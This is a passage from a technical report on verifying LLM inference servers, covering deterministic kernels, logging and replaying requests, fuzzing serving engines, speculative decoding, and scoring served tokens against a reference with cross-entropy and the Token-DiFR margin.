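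A verifier therefore learns little from generating a second answer and comparing the two position by position. If one answer has "Queens, New York" where the other has "New York City", the words after that no longer line up, even if both answers are good. Replaying the served text, covered in the next section, avoids this by giving the reference the same words as the server.

Chu and colleagues also tracked the keys and values in the cache. Until the first flip, while the text was still the same, the cache's distance from the reference stayed roughly constant, whereas Yuan and colleagues had assumed that rounding errors build up as an answer gets longer. At the flip, the distance jumped by a factor of more than 40 in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. If the distance also stays roughly constant over matching text in longer answers and with other sources of noise, a token late in a replay should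 be about as easy to compare as an early one.

### What exact equality gains

The alternative is to remove the noise, so that any difference raises an alarm. An operator who tests 10,000 sound batches a day using a statistical check with a 1% false-positive rate will get about 100 false alarms a day. An exact check should give none, unless the record of the conditions is wrong or incomplete.

It also needs less evidence. Suppose a faulty server agrees with the reference on 95% of tokens, and mismatches are independent. Its chance of getting through 100 tokens without a mismatch is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Rare faults still require enough samples. Cankaya gives the probability of finding at least one false record as

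P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

where p is the share of false records and k the number the verifier checks at random. To find a problem affecting 1% of records with 95% probability, the verifier has to check about 300, whether the provider has served a million requests or a billion.

Exact comparison could be especially useful for detecting the defective GPUs described in the previous section. Their errors may be too small to distinguish from benign noise, but healthy GPUs of the same model produce identical bits under identical conditions. A verifier that compared logits or internal values would therefore detect even a tiny error on one GPU.

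Higher precision makes reruns nearly identical, but running everything in 32 bits roughly doubles memory use and time. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 just before each multiplication, which uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit inference. Up to 3.4% of answers still diverged, so a verifier could not treat every difference as a fault.

### Batch-invariant kernels

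The simplest way to make matrix multiplication batch-invariant is to use one kernel configuration for all batch sizes. Attention is harder because its sums get longer as the text grows. Ordinary kernels split each sum into as many pieces as it takes to keep the GPU busy. Thinking Machines Lab instead fixes the size of each piece. With 1,000 tokens in the cache and a piece size of 256, there are always three full pieces and one of 232.

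The serving engine also has to divide long prompts consistently. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that SGLang normally puts as many tokens as will fit into each prefill pass, so where it cuts one prompt can depend on the length of another. In deterministic mode, it cuts only at multiples of the piece size. LMSYS ran each of several prompts 50 times on Qwen3-8B. The normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode produced only one for each prompt.

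How much determinism slows inference depends on the kernels and the workload. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% with two attention kernels. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24–36% fewer tokens per second when all requests were available from the start. The slowdown can be worse when only one user needs determinism, because the whole batch has to use the slower kernels. In one such test, a single request out of eleven cut throughput from 931 to 415 tokens per second. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek claims a much smaller slowdown for the batch-invariant kernels in its V4 model, so the larger slowdowns are probably due as much to immature software as to any fundamental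 limit.

Support is now fairly broad. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature as beta, but lists support for NVIDIA GPUs from the A100's generation onwards and for some AMD and Intel chips. vLLM originally required an H100 or newer. The tested models include large mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3. Under tensor parallelism, vLLM adds the chips' results in a fixed order, though it does not yet guarantee this for a few unusual tensor sizes.

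SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar option that works with several attention kernels, though prefix caching works with only some of them. The option sets a default seed of 42, which a verifier has to use for requests that did not specify a seed.

Turning on vLLM's batch-invariance setting does not guarantee that a deployment is batch-invariant. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tested vLLM's first implementation and found that none of the small models they tried gave the same results at different batch sizes, though they did not test the model the implementation's developers had used. monishver11, in *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, describes a later vLLM test that requires speculative and ordinary decoding to produce the same text. With batch invariance switched on, the test still failed intermittently on L4 GPUs but passed on other hardware. Before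 relying on exact equality, an operator should run the same prompts at many batch sizes on every GPU model in use.

### Replaying the recorded batch

Cankaya's approach keeps the ordinary kernels and records what the verifier needs to reproduce their rounding. The record includes the GPU model, the exact weights in their served format, how work is divided among chips, all software versions, and the batch size at every pass through the model. For decoding alone, batch size adds only one number per pass. But continuous batching often mixes prefill and decode in the same pass, and the server must then also record each request's phase and length. The verifier also needs the sampling settings and seed, since this record covers only the model's arithmetic.

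This barely slows the provider, but it makes checking slower. Prefill and decode can round differently, so a verifier using the same kernels has to go through the answer token by token at the recorded batch sizes, rather than process it all in one fast pass. The verifier should be able to replace the other users' text with arbitrary text of the right length, because only the number of neighbouring requests mattered in Cankaya's tests.

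The verifier may not need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary CPU. It copies how their matrix circuits group and truncate numbers, and the order in which each kernel adds. Cankaya ran the GPUs' approximate functions on every possible 32-bit input and stored the results in tables. NVIDIA does not document which kernel its matrix library uses for each matrix size, so he catalogued this in advance.

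The emulator matched every intermediate value in the feed-forward block of Qwen3-4B, the part of a layer that follows attention, on an A100, L40, L40S and H100. In the attention block, it matched all 71 million values at a sequence length of 4,000 tokens. Cankaya also validated a full pass through the model's 36 layers. This is strong evidence that apparently random noise can be predicted, though the model tested is small. The emulator does not yet handle mixture-of-experts layers or chips from makers other than NVIDIA. On the H100, it cannot reproduce some proprietary kernels that NVIDIA's library occasionally uses for sequences under 250 tokens. If a kernel uses atomic adds, logging batch sizes does not make its output reproducible.

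Emulation is much slower than running a GPU, so it is practical only for checking samples. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens on a model with 100 billion active parameters would take 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used in a day for all traffic on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access. By the formula above, checking that many sequences would give a 96% chance of finding a problem that affected 0.1% of sequences.

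### Rechecking only some of the work

LLM-42 lets the server decode with its usual fast kernels, then checks the tokens before releasing them. After generating a fixed number of tokens, such as 32, the server runs them through the model again in a single pass. This pass always has the same shape, so its kernels always add numbers in the same order. If it produces the same tokens, the server sends them to the user. Otherwise, the server keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the next token from the checking pass, and regenerates the rest. It also replaces the cached keys and values with those from the checking pass, so rounding in the fast kernels cannot affect later tokens.

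Larger windows take less time to check per token because a larger pass makes better use of the GPU. Checking takes up to 0.75 milliseconds per token with small windows and only 0.05 with windows of 512 tokens. But a mismatch in a large window wastes more work. Gond and colleagues had to regenerate about 7% of tokens with windows of 32 and 46% with windows of 256. They therefore checked small windows from several requests together.

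When one request in eleven needed determinism, LLM-42 came within 3% of normal throughput. When every request needed it, LLM-42 still beat SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight offline workloads. But *CoRun* (2026), which presents a rival method that pads batches to a fixed shape, reports that LLM-42 was slower than batch-invariant kernels in its own test of fully deterministic traffic. The evidence for LLM-42 is therefore strongest where few requests need determinism. The LLM-42 prototype cannot share a prefix cache between requests or work with speculative decoding.

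MarginGate uses a deterministic pass to recompute only the steps where the gap between the top two logits is below a threshold. If the result differs, the server replaces the token and its entry in the cache. This restored identical greedy outputs while recomputing about 19% of steps on Llama-3.1-8B and 15% on Qwen2.5-14B. On the DeepSeek-distilled model, near-ties were so common that almost half the steps had to be recomputed.

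Chu and colleagues choose the threshold by trying several values and taking the lowest that makes every calibration answer repeat exactly. This does not guarantee the same result on new text, hardware or batch sizes, because a flip above the threshold goes unchecked. MarginGate also leaves ordinary rounding in place at most steps, so the logits may differ even when the tokens match. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) instead explores training models to have wider gaps, but this changes the weights, so the reference would have to use the new weights.

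| Method | What a verifier needs besides weights, prompt and sampling settings | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | GPU model, software versions and parallelism | Slower serving, often by a quarter to a half | Unsupported models or chips, and comparison across GPU generations |
| Replay of recorded batches | The same, plus kernels and the shape of every pass | Slow checking, with little burden on the server | Atomic adds, incomplete logs, and kernels the emulator lacks |
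| LLM-42 | GPU model, software versions and the shape of the checking pass | Rechecking and regenerating tokens | Prefix sharing, speculative decoding, and comparison across GPU generations |
| MarginGate | The deterministic pass's settings and the gap threshold | Rechecking 15–50% of steps in the main tests | Flips above the threshold, and any exact comparison of logits |

### Why statistics are still necessary

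All four methods require control over the server or detailed information about it, and a customer testing someone else's endpoint usually has neither. Even within one company, the reference may run on a different chip from the server, and batch invariance does not make an A100 and an H100 round the same way. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes kernels that use only standard arithmetic instructions, so that different NVIDIA architectures would produce bitwise identical results. A company that also uses TPUs or Amazon's chips would need the same guarantee across very different hardware and compilers.

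Without such a guarantee, the verifier needs a threshold calibrated on the honest pool. A provider could still use exact checks within each group of identical servers and statistical checks between groups.

Even with better kernels, statistical checks would still have the advantage of allowing a reference built on a different engine. Such a reference will introduce some benign noise, but it is much less likely to share the server's bugs. The simplest way to reproduce a server's rounding exactly is to run a copy of its software, which contains the same bugs. The checking pass in LLM-42 has the same limitation, since it uses the same model and weights as the fast pass.

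## Recording requests and replaying them

A verifier needs a conversation's token ids to replay it, because the same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way. Token ids are the numbers of the vocabulary entries that the model reads and writes. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of "HAVING", which a model might generate as "H" and "AVING" but a tokeniser might later split into "HAV" and "ING". If the verifier replays the second version, the reference scores tokens that the server never produced, and a correctly generated answer may look faulty.

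Tool use causes similar problems. When a model outputs a tool call, the server parses it into a structured object and turns it back into text on the next turn. This can change the spacing, and some parsers repair invalid JSON, which hides the model's actual output. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the exact token ids of the templated prompt and the answer.

Its developers added this feature for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from answers it has sampled. The training program recomputes the probability of every token that the serving engine produced. This is the same operation as a replay, which is why much of the practical experience with replaying comes from reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections* also lists retokenisation as one of three causes of disagreement between the training program and the serving engine.

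### What to log

| Record | Details that are easy to miss |
|---|---|
| Prompt and answer as token ids | The end-of-sequence token, and the original messages |
| Sampling settings | Defaults, penalties and the order of the filters |
| Seed | The request's own seed and the method that turns it into random numbers |
| Weights | A hash of the files the server loaded, and the number format of each part |
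| Software | Versions of the engine and its libraries, and the full configuration in effect |
| Server | Machine, chip model and how the model is divided among chips |
| Load | Arrival time, cancellations, reuse of cached text and, where possible, batch size at each pass |
| Token probabilities, if available | Whether they come from before or after temperature and filtering |

Replaying the logged prompt ids can't reveal a template error, because the ids already reflect whatever template the server used. To catch one, the verifier has to rebuild the prompt from the original messages with a trusted template and compare the resulting ids with the logged ones.

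The configuration should include settings left at their defaults. *vLLM V0 to V1* (2026) describes moving a reinforcement-learning system from vLLM 0.8.5 to 0.18.1. The developers had not set prefix caching or asynchronous scheduling, so the newer release applied its own defaults. The newer release also returned probabilities calculated before temperature and filtering were applied, while the training program expected probabilities calculated afterwards. In the four-token example from the first section, the leading token has a probability of 0.64 at temperature 1 and 0.86 at 0.5, so confusing the two kinds of probability would make a correctly working server look badly wrong.

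vLLM's *Reproducibility* explains that the engine's global seed defaults to 0. But requests without their own seed draw from a shared stream of random numbers, so their draws also depend on earlier traffic. A provider can avoid this by assigning each request a seed and logging it.

Unless batch invariance is switched on, an exact replay needs the batch record described in the previous section. A statistical replay does not need this record, but recording batch sizes still lets the verifier compare scores at high and low load.

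For mixture-of-experts models, some builds of vLLM can also record which experts processed each token. The reference can then send each token to the same experts, which removes one harmless source of mismatch but would hide a routing fault. NVIDIA's *Add New Models*, a guide to validating models for reinforcement learning, includes a test for gaps in these records, because a few were missing when vLLM combined prefix caching with processing long prompts in pieces.

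*IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing providers, has the server save the logits whenever it chooses a token or expert. The proposal treats the storage needed as minor because the server can delete the logits after a set period if nobody requests an audit. But with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and 2 bytes per logit, the logits for each token take 300 KB, compared with 4 bytes for a token id. A 1,000-token answer would need 300 MB, so a busy server could need a lot of storage even if it kept the logits only briefly.

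### Choosing the reference

Hugging Face Transformers, a library that many developers use to publish their models' code, is the usual independent reference. It has its own implementation of most models and no elaborate scheduler, so it can expose faults in an engine's kernels, batching or cache. NVIDIA compares it with vLLM by calculating

(1/n) Σᵢ exp(|log pᵢ − log qᵢ|),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the two programs give to served token i. A result of 1 means perfect agreement. At equal precision, NVIDIA investigates anything above 1.05, which corresponds to an average difference of about 5% in probability.

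Transformers can still make the same mistakes as the server, because serving engines usually load the same weights, configuration and tokeniser files. If the published chat template is wrong, both programs may use it. A reference with the same weights also cannot show that the weights themselves are damaged or incomplete. NVIDIA runs a separate scan for vocabulary entries that seem untrained, and found 1,039 near-zero entries out of 131,072 in one 8-billion-parameter model.

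An independent implementation may also add noise. Karvonen and colleagues found that, on two 8-billion-parameter models, Transformers agreed with vLLM about as well as vLLM runs on different hardware agreed with each other. On the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the disagreement between Transformers and vLLM was about as large as the effect of an 8-bit KV cache, so they excluded Transformers from the main honest pool for that model. They also had to copy vLLM's sampling procedure into Transformers so that the same seed would select the same token.

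Comparing an engine with an older release of itself is a good way to find regressions, which are faults introduced by an upgrade. In *vLLM V0 to V1*, the new release matched the old one only after the developers fixed the probabilities and the defaults, changed how the engine loaded new weights during generation, and computed the last layer in 32 bits, as the training program did. But this comparison cannot reveal a bug that both versions contain, so agreement does not prove that the new release is correct. The old engine kept its cached state when new weights arrived, and the developers deliberately copied this behaviour to get a match.

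Running the same engine on other hardware can reveal a defective chip or a compiler fault on one platform, but it misses errors in the engine's logic. A provider can also keep the same hardware and switch off the engine's optimisations. When NVIDIA did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 96 of 515 log-probabilities for prompt tokens differed by more than the tolerance of about 0.001, and the largest difference was 0.39. NVIDIA regards such differences as normal, so a provider using an unoptimised reference has to allow for them.

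A higher-precision run shows how much error rounding introduces, including rounding that the specification permits, so its results will differ from those of a correct 16-bit server. *Defeating the trainer-generator* describes a system where vLLM generated text in bf16 while the training program used 32 bits, and attributes a training failure to this difference in precision. A verifier that uses a 32-bit reference has to accept the same difference as harmless, which can hide small faults. If the reference also runs the server's code, it will repeat any logic errors in that code.

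Separate programs can agree exactly. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports identical results from vLLM and the training program TorchTitan on Qwen3 1.7B, building on vLLM's batch-invariant kernels. But if two programs agree because they share kernels, comparing their outputs will not reveal a bug in those kernels. A provider could use a closely matched reference for most replays to detect small deviations, and an independent reference for a smaller sample to look for shared bugs.

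The reference may also be wrong. In a user forum thread, *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a developer suspected that a vLLM upgrade had harmed training, but the fault was in how their own training program loaded saved weights.

### Scoring the whole answer in one pass

To replay a request, the verifier appends the answer ids to the prompt ids and runs them through the reference in a single prefill pass, with prefix caching switched off. The logits at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point and predict the next token. With a 500-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, counting from 1, the logits at position 500 score the first answer token and those at position 1,499 score the last. If the verifier misaligns the logits and the tokens by one position, almost every answer will look wrong.

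Suppose "have" and "know" were nearly tied for the 200th answer token, and the server chose "have" where the reference would have chosen "know". The reference scores token 201 with "have" as the preceding token, because that is what the server produced. The flip therefore counts as one mismatch, and both computations use the same text at every later position. If the server sampled with a seed, the verifier also has to advance the random stream one step per token, so that token 201 gets the same random noise as it did on the server.

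Prefill and decode may use different kernels, so small differences in log-probabilities remain even when nothing is wrong. NVIDIA has a test that generates long answers in vLLM, scores the same text in one prefill pass, and checks that the two sets of log-probabilities are nearly identical. A provider should run a test like this first, because a large gap between prefill and decode would affect every replay.

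A replay scores only the tokens that the server produced. If a fault makes the server exclude certain tokens, the ones it picks instead may all look plausible. NVIDIA notes this weakness and suggests also generating text with the other program and scoring it the same way, but did not do this in its own tests. Knowing the seed also helps, and would have helped with Anthropic's top-k bug.

### What a replay costs

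Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work, rather than their own measurements, for the estimate that prefill processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decode. On that estimate, replaying 1% of output tokens takes between 0.2% (1%/5) and 0.33% (1%/3) of the compute used for decoding.

The reference also has to process the prompts, which can cost more than the answers. If the verifier replays a share f of requests, with prompts of P tokens, answers of O tokens and a prefill speed r times that of decoding, the cost relative to decoding is

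f × (P + O) / (r × O).

With 4,000-token prompts, 500-token answers and r = 4 (decoding a token takes four times as much compute as prefilling one), replaying 1% of requests uses 2.25% as much compute as decoding did. That is 0.75% of total serving compute, which also includes processing the prompts. The share is higher if the server reuses cached prompts and the verifier recomputes them. An exact replay that goes through the answer token by token also uses more compute, because it can't process the answer as prefill.

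An occasional spot check costs little. Karvonen and colleagues put the price of generating tokens at a few dollars per million, so generating 10,000 tokens costs a few cents.

### How many requests to replay

The formula in the previous section also gives the number of random requests a verifier needs to include at least one affected request with 95% probability:

k = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p),

rounded up, where p is the share of requests affected. Anthropic's misrouting bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. The verifier would have needed 373 requests in the first case and 18 in the second.

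A sample of 373 requests is likely to include an affected one, but the verifier may not recognise it. A single bad answer can have too little effect on the average to be noticed, and it may be too short to identify on its own. To collect 20 affected requests at a rate of 0.8%, the verifier would have to replay about 2,500. The formula also assumes independent draws, but the misrouting was sticky, so 373 requests from a few conversations would have been much weaker evidence than 373 from different users.

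Random sampling leaves few examples from small parts of the fleet. Suppose a provider has ten kinds of server, one of which handles 0.5% of traffic. A random sample of 1,000 requests will include about five from that kind, whereas taking 100 from each kind gives 100 with the same total sample size. The provider should divide the sample by individual server, hardware and load, because some faults affect only one machine, one platform or certain batch sizes. To estimate the share of bad answers across all traffic, it then weights each group's result by that group's share of traffic.

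### Live traffic or test prompts

Recording live traffic captures what users received under real load, with the long conversations, tools and languages they use. But the verifier has to keep private text at least until the replay is finished, even if engineers see only the scores.

Synthetic prompts avoid the privacy problem, and a provider can share them with an outside verifier. They can also cover conditions that are rare in live traffic. NVIDIA recommends testing sequences of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens at batch sizes of 1, 8 and 32, with greedy decoding and with sampling, on real text and simple number sequences. But a fixed test set cannot represent everything users send, and prompts sent to an idle server miss faults that depend on load.

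A dishonest provider could also treat requests differently when it recognises them as tests. In *IMMACULATE*, the auditor sends queries that look like an ordinary user's and identifies itself only after receiving the answers. The server returns a cryptographic commitment to its logits with each answer, so the provider cannot change the logits after learning that the request was a test.

Some faults appear only when one request affects another. NVIDIA's guide includes a test that prompts a model to continue a sequence of numbers, then sends a second request with the answer appended to the prompt. vLLM 0.13.0 continued the sequence in the second answer, but in vLLM 0.14.0 a prefix-caching bug corrupted 2,047 of that answer's 2,048 tokens.

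### Testing many requests at once

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, search for such faults automatically. Their program GRIEF is a fuzzer, a tool that generates many variations of an input and looks for failures. Its inputs are timed sequences of events, such as sending several requests, cancelling one of them or disconnecting. For example, a sequence can fill the cache with one set of requests and then send a burst of others that compete for the space. GRIEF changes the timing, adds or removes events, and joins parts of different sequences. It uses measurements such as latency and cache use to choose which sequences to vary further.

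GRIEF keeps a prompt fixed while varying the surrounding requests. If an answer changes, it replays the sequence with deterministic decoding and checks the first token that differs. If the original token is still among the replay's top candidates and almost as probable as the new choice, GRIEF discards the difference as a near-tie. Otherwise, it flags the difference as a possible bug.

Zhao and colleagues report that GRIEF found 15 potential vulnerabilities after running for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, and that the engines' developers confirmed 10 of them. The breakdown by type covers only 13: seven in which requests corrupted stored state or other requests' results, four severe slowdowns, and two crashes or hangs. The developers confirmed all seven corruption faults.

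Zhao and colleagues tested how one cache bug affected answers by giving Qwen3-8B mathematics problems alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request that triggered the bug. In one problem, a woman receives 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits, for a total of 87. The model answered correctly when the problem ran alone, but in all ten trials with the triggering request it left out the 24 and answered 63. Its reasoning was still fluent, and the server reported no error. Changing the text of the triggering request did not change the corrupted answers.

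Sending the problem by itself would never have exposed this bug. A replay of the served answer could have flagged the tokens where the model began to leave out the 24, but the final "63" follows from the faulty sum and might look normal. Engineers need the timing of the neighbouring requests to reproduce such a fault, so the log should include arrival times and cancellations. For this bug at least, they could have replaced the other users' text with synthetic prompts.

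The other faults show why a token check cannot replace ordinary monitoring. One client, sending one valid request at a time, raised other users' median wait for a first token from 12 milliseconds to 19 seconds, and then they stopped receiving answers. Another sequence of 53 events crashed SGLang in about ten seconds, although the server accepted each type of request on its own.

Most of this testing used a model with only half a billion parameters, on servers the researchers controlled, so it does not show how often these faults affect commercial services. A run that finds no bugs does not prove that none remain.

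### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small draft model usually proposes the tokens. In the original algorithm, if the draft model gives a proposed token probability p and the large model gives it q, the server accepts it with probability min(1, q/p). After a rejection, the server samples a replacement from the positive part of q − p over the whole vocabulary, rescaled to add up to 1. If it accepts every proposal, it samples one extra token from the large model.

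Suppose the draft model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the large model gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The server accepts a proposed A half the time and always accepts a proposed B or C. After rejecting A, it chooses B with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3. Overall, it produces each token with exactly the large model's probability. But A is valid only if the server accepted it as a proposal, because the server never draws A after a rejection.

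Karvonen and colleagues propose logging whether each token was an accepted proposal from the draft model, a replacement after a rejection or a bonus token. The verifier runs the draft model and the large model over the served text in one pass each, then calculates how probable each token was given its label and the seed. The verifier also needs the draft model's weights and version, and details such as how many tokens it proposes at a time. Since the draft model is usually small, the large model's pass still takes most of the compute.

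Karvonen and colleagues have not tested this procedure, partly because the version of vLLM they used, 0.10.0, did not yet support speculative decoding. Later versions do, and *Diving into speculative decoding training support for vLLM with Speculators v0.3.0* (Schmitt-Ulms, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes tools for training a newer type of draft model, Eagle3, that runs in vLLM. Variants of speculative decoding can use different rules for accepting and replacing tokens, and each variant would need its own log format and verification code. It is also unclear how well fuzzing covers speculative decoding, because Zhao and colleagues list it both among the modes GRIEF can handle and among those it might support in future.

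## Scoring the served tokens against the reference

Replaying an answer gives the verifier the reference's logits at every position, alongside the token the server produced there. The verifier then has to score each position so that the score is low when the server is correct and higher when it is faulty.

### Mismatches at temperature 0

At temperature 0, the simplest score for a served token is 0 if it matches the reference's top-ranked token and 1 otherwise. The average score over many tokens is the mismatch rate.

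*token-difr*, a Python package for such checks, reports the same thing as a match rate. According to its documentation, providers of open-weight models generally match the reference on at least 95% of tokens, and often on more than 98% if they return token ids. With 20,000 tokens, the match rate varies by about 0.1 percentage points between runs, which is the expected sampling error for independent tokens at a 98% match rate (√(0.98 × 0.02 / 20,000) ≈ 0.001).

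A model's top choices can change much more than its accuracy does. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a proposal for proving inference correct layer by layer, compares a 32-bit model with the altered version that its proofs use. On Wikipedia text, the altered version's next-word accuracy was only 1.3 percentage points lower, but the two versions had different top choices at about 15% of positions. This disagreement rate would probably be lower on a model's own greedy answers, which contain fewer positions where several continuations are about equally likely.

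A mismatch rate counts a near-tie the same as a serious error. A served token whose reference logit is 0.05 below the top one counts as one mismatch, and so does a token 6 below. The verifier can instead record the gap between the top logit and the served token's logit, which is 0 for a match, tiny for a near-tie and large for a token that is very unlikely under the reference.

Greedy answers also can't reveal sampling errors, such as a wrong seed or a temperature of 1.1 instead of the specified 1.0. Karvonen and colleagues add that a dishonest provider could run the correct model for temperature-0 requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

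### Cross-entropy

For answers sampled at ordinary temperatures, a verifier without the seed can ask how probable the served tokens were. Cross-entropy is the average

H = −(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the reference gives to served token i after applying the specified temperature and filters. Suppose the reference has to choose between tokens A, B and C, with logits 5.0, 4.6 and 2.0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 0.58, 0.39 and 0.03, so serving A scores 0.54, B scores 0.94 and C scores 3.54. A correct server will produce all three from time to time, and its average over many such positions is 0.785.

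A damaged model usually raises the average because it more often picks tokens that the reference considers unlikely. But the average also depends on how predictable the text is. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a list of consecutive numbers has a much lower cross-entropy than a list of random ones, even if the server produced both correctly. A verifier can remove part of this effect by subtracting from each token's score the average score that a correct server would get at that position (0.785 in the example).

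A server can produce the right average with the wrong probabilities. Suppose a faulty server chooses A 39% of the time, B 61% of the time and never chooses C. Its cross-entropy is 0.39 × 0.54 + 0.61 × 0.94 = 0.784, almost the same as a correct server's 0.785, even though it has reversed the order of the two leading tokens and dropped the third. Many different sets of probabilities give the same average, so the verifier can't distinguish them by checking that number alone.

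The average can also fall when something is wrong. If a server applies a top-p of 0.85 instead of 0.95, it drops more of the unlikely tokens, and the remaining tokens score lower. On Llama 3.1 8B, this fault reduced the cross-entropy from 0.50 to 0.37, so a check that flags only high values would have missed it.

### How a seed fixes the choice of token

Most serving engines, including vLLM, draw tokens by a method called Gumbel-max sampling. The engine uses the seed to generate a random number U between 0 and 1 for each token in the vocabulary and converts it into noise with the formula

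g = −log(−log U),

given in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019). Noise of this kind follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution. The engine multiplies each token's noise by the temperature T, adds it to the token's logit, and serves the token with the highest sum.

This procedure selects each token with exactly the probability that the softmax formula gives it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) has a full proof, but there is also a shorter argument. Let E = −log U, which behaves like a random waiting time, and let w = exp(ℓ/T) for a token with logit ℓ. Dividing the token's sum by T gives

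ℓ/T + g = log w − log E = −log(E/w),

so the token with the highest sum is the one with the smallest E/w. Dividing a waiting time by w makes the event happen w times as fast on average. In a race between such events, each one comes first with a probability proportional to its speed, so the token wins with probability w divided by the sum of all the w's. That is the softmax probability.

The method suits GPUs because it never has to calculate the probabilities. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a way to sample from a distribution using only unnormalised log-probabilities (logits). *FlashSampling* (2026), a fast implementation, goes through the vocabulary and keeps only the highest sum so far and its token. If top-k or top-p excludes a token, the engine can set its logit to minus infinity so that it is never chosen.

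All the randomness comes from the noise, so a reference with the same seed should pick the same token as the server unless their logits differ.

The simplest score that uses the seed is exact match, the share of served tokens that match the reference's draw. In Karvonen and colleagues' main experiment, correct servers running the two 8-billion-parameter models matched on 99% of tokens. The rate fell to 97% with an 8-bit KV cache and to 92% with 4-bit weights.

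Even with the wrong seed, 76% of tokens matched on Llama 3.1 8B, 79% on Qwen3-8B and 85% on Qwen3-30B-A3B. At most positions, one token is so probable that sampling with different noise still selects it. A match rate of 85% may therefore occur even when the seeds are different.

Like the greedy mismatch rate, exact match ignores the size of a disagreement. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a correct server on A100 GPUs matched a reference on H200s 97% of the time, while an H200 server with an 8-bit KV cache matched 96% of the time. A threshold between these rates would be hard to set.

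### The Token-DiFR margin

Token-DiFR, the main score that Karvonen and colleagues propose, measures how far the served token fell short of winning:

score = min( maxᵢ(ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (ℓₛ + T·gₛ), Δmax ),

where ℓᵢ is the reference's logit for token i, gᵢ the token's noise, s the served token and Δmax the highest score allowed. The verifier takes the best sum in the vocabulary, subtracts the served token's sum, and cuts the result off at Δmax.

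Here are the three tokens from before at T = 1, with noise added:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Sum | Score if served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 0 |
| B | 4.6 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

With this seed, the server should have produced A. If it produced B, rounding could be the reason, because neighbouring bf16 values between 4 and 8 are about 0.03 apart and a few rounding steps could close the gap of 0.1. The gap to C is 2.2, or about 70 steps, which rounding could hardly explain. Without the seed, neither B nor C would be suspicious on its own, because a correct server picks B 39% of the time and C 3% of the time.

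Multiplying the noise by T selects the same token as dividing the logits by T, but it keeps the score on the scale of the logits. Rounding errors arise in the logits whatever the temperature, so scores at different temperatures are easier to compare. At T = 0 the noise disappears, and the score becomes the gap between the top logit and the served token's logit.

If the server produces a token that the reference's top-k or top-p filter would have removed, the verifier treats the token's sum as minus infinity. The difference is then infinite, so the verifier caps the token's score at the maximum, Δmax. Without this cap, a single filtered token would make a whole batch's average infinite.

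A filtered token does not prove that the server is faulty, because rounding can move a token across the edge of the filter. About 0.05% of tokens from correct servers running the 8-billion-parameter models were filtered, compared with about 0.9% when the weights were in 4 bits. A server can also be faulty without serving any filtered tokens. If it uses a top-p of 0.85 instead of the specified 0.95, every token it serves also passes the reference's wider filter. But the server's narrower filter sometimes excludes the token that should have won, and the token served instead can score far below it. On Llama 3.1 8B, one token in a thousand from this server had a margin of at least 3.48, compared with 0.12 for a correct server.

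Karvonen and colleagues also tried converting the margin into a likelihood, log Φ(−Δ/σ), where Δ is the margin before any cut-off, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the typical size of the numerical noise. With σ at 0.08, a margin of 0.1 gives about −2.3 and a margin of 2.2 gives about −380. This weights large disagreements much more heavily, but it improved detection only modestly, mainly for rare bugs, and it also requires calibrating σ.

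### The main experiment

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested these scores on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used 2,000 prompts from UltraChat, a dataset of conversations, and generated up to 512 tokens for each. The specification was vLLM with bf16 weights, a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.95, a top-k of 50 and a fixed seed.

They ran each model in nine main configurations. One was the reference, on H200 GPUs. Four more were correct but numerically different: H200s with the model split across four chips, A100s with and without that split, and Hugging Face Transformers in place of vLLM. The last four each had one fault: 4-bit weights, an 8-bit KV cache, a temperature of 1.1 or the wrong seed. They also tested extra faults, including a simulated sampling bug.

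Each run produced roughly 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. The researchers scored them all against the reference, used half to choose the detector's settings, and kept the other half for testing. They then drew batches of 1 to 10,000 tokens at random, averaged the scores in each batch, and measured how well the average separated faulty servers from correct ones.

Qwen3-30B-A3B was the hardest case. For each fault and batch size, the table gives the AUC over all thresholds, then the AUC restricted to thresholds with a false-positive rate below 1%.

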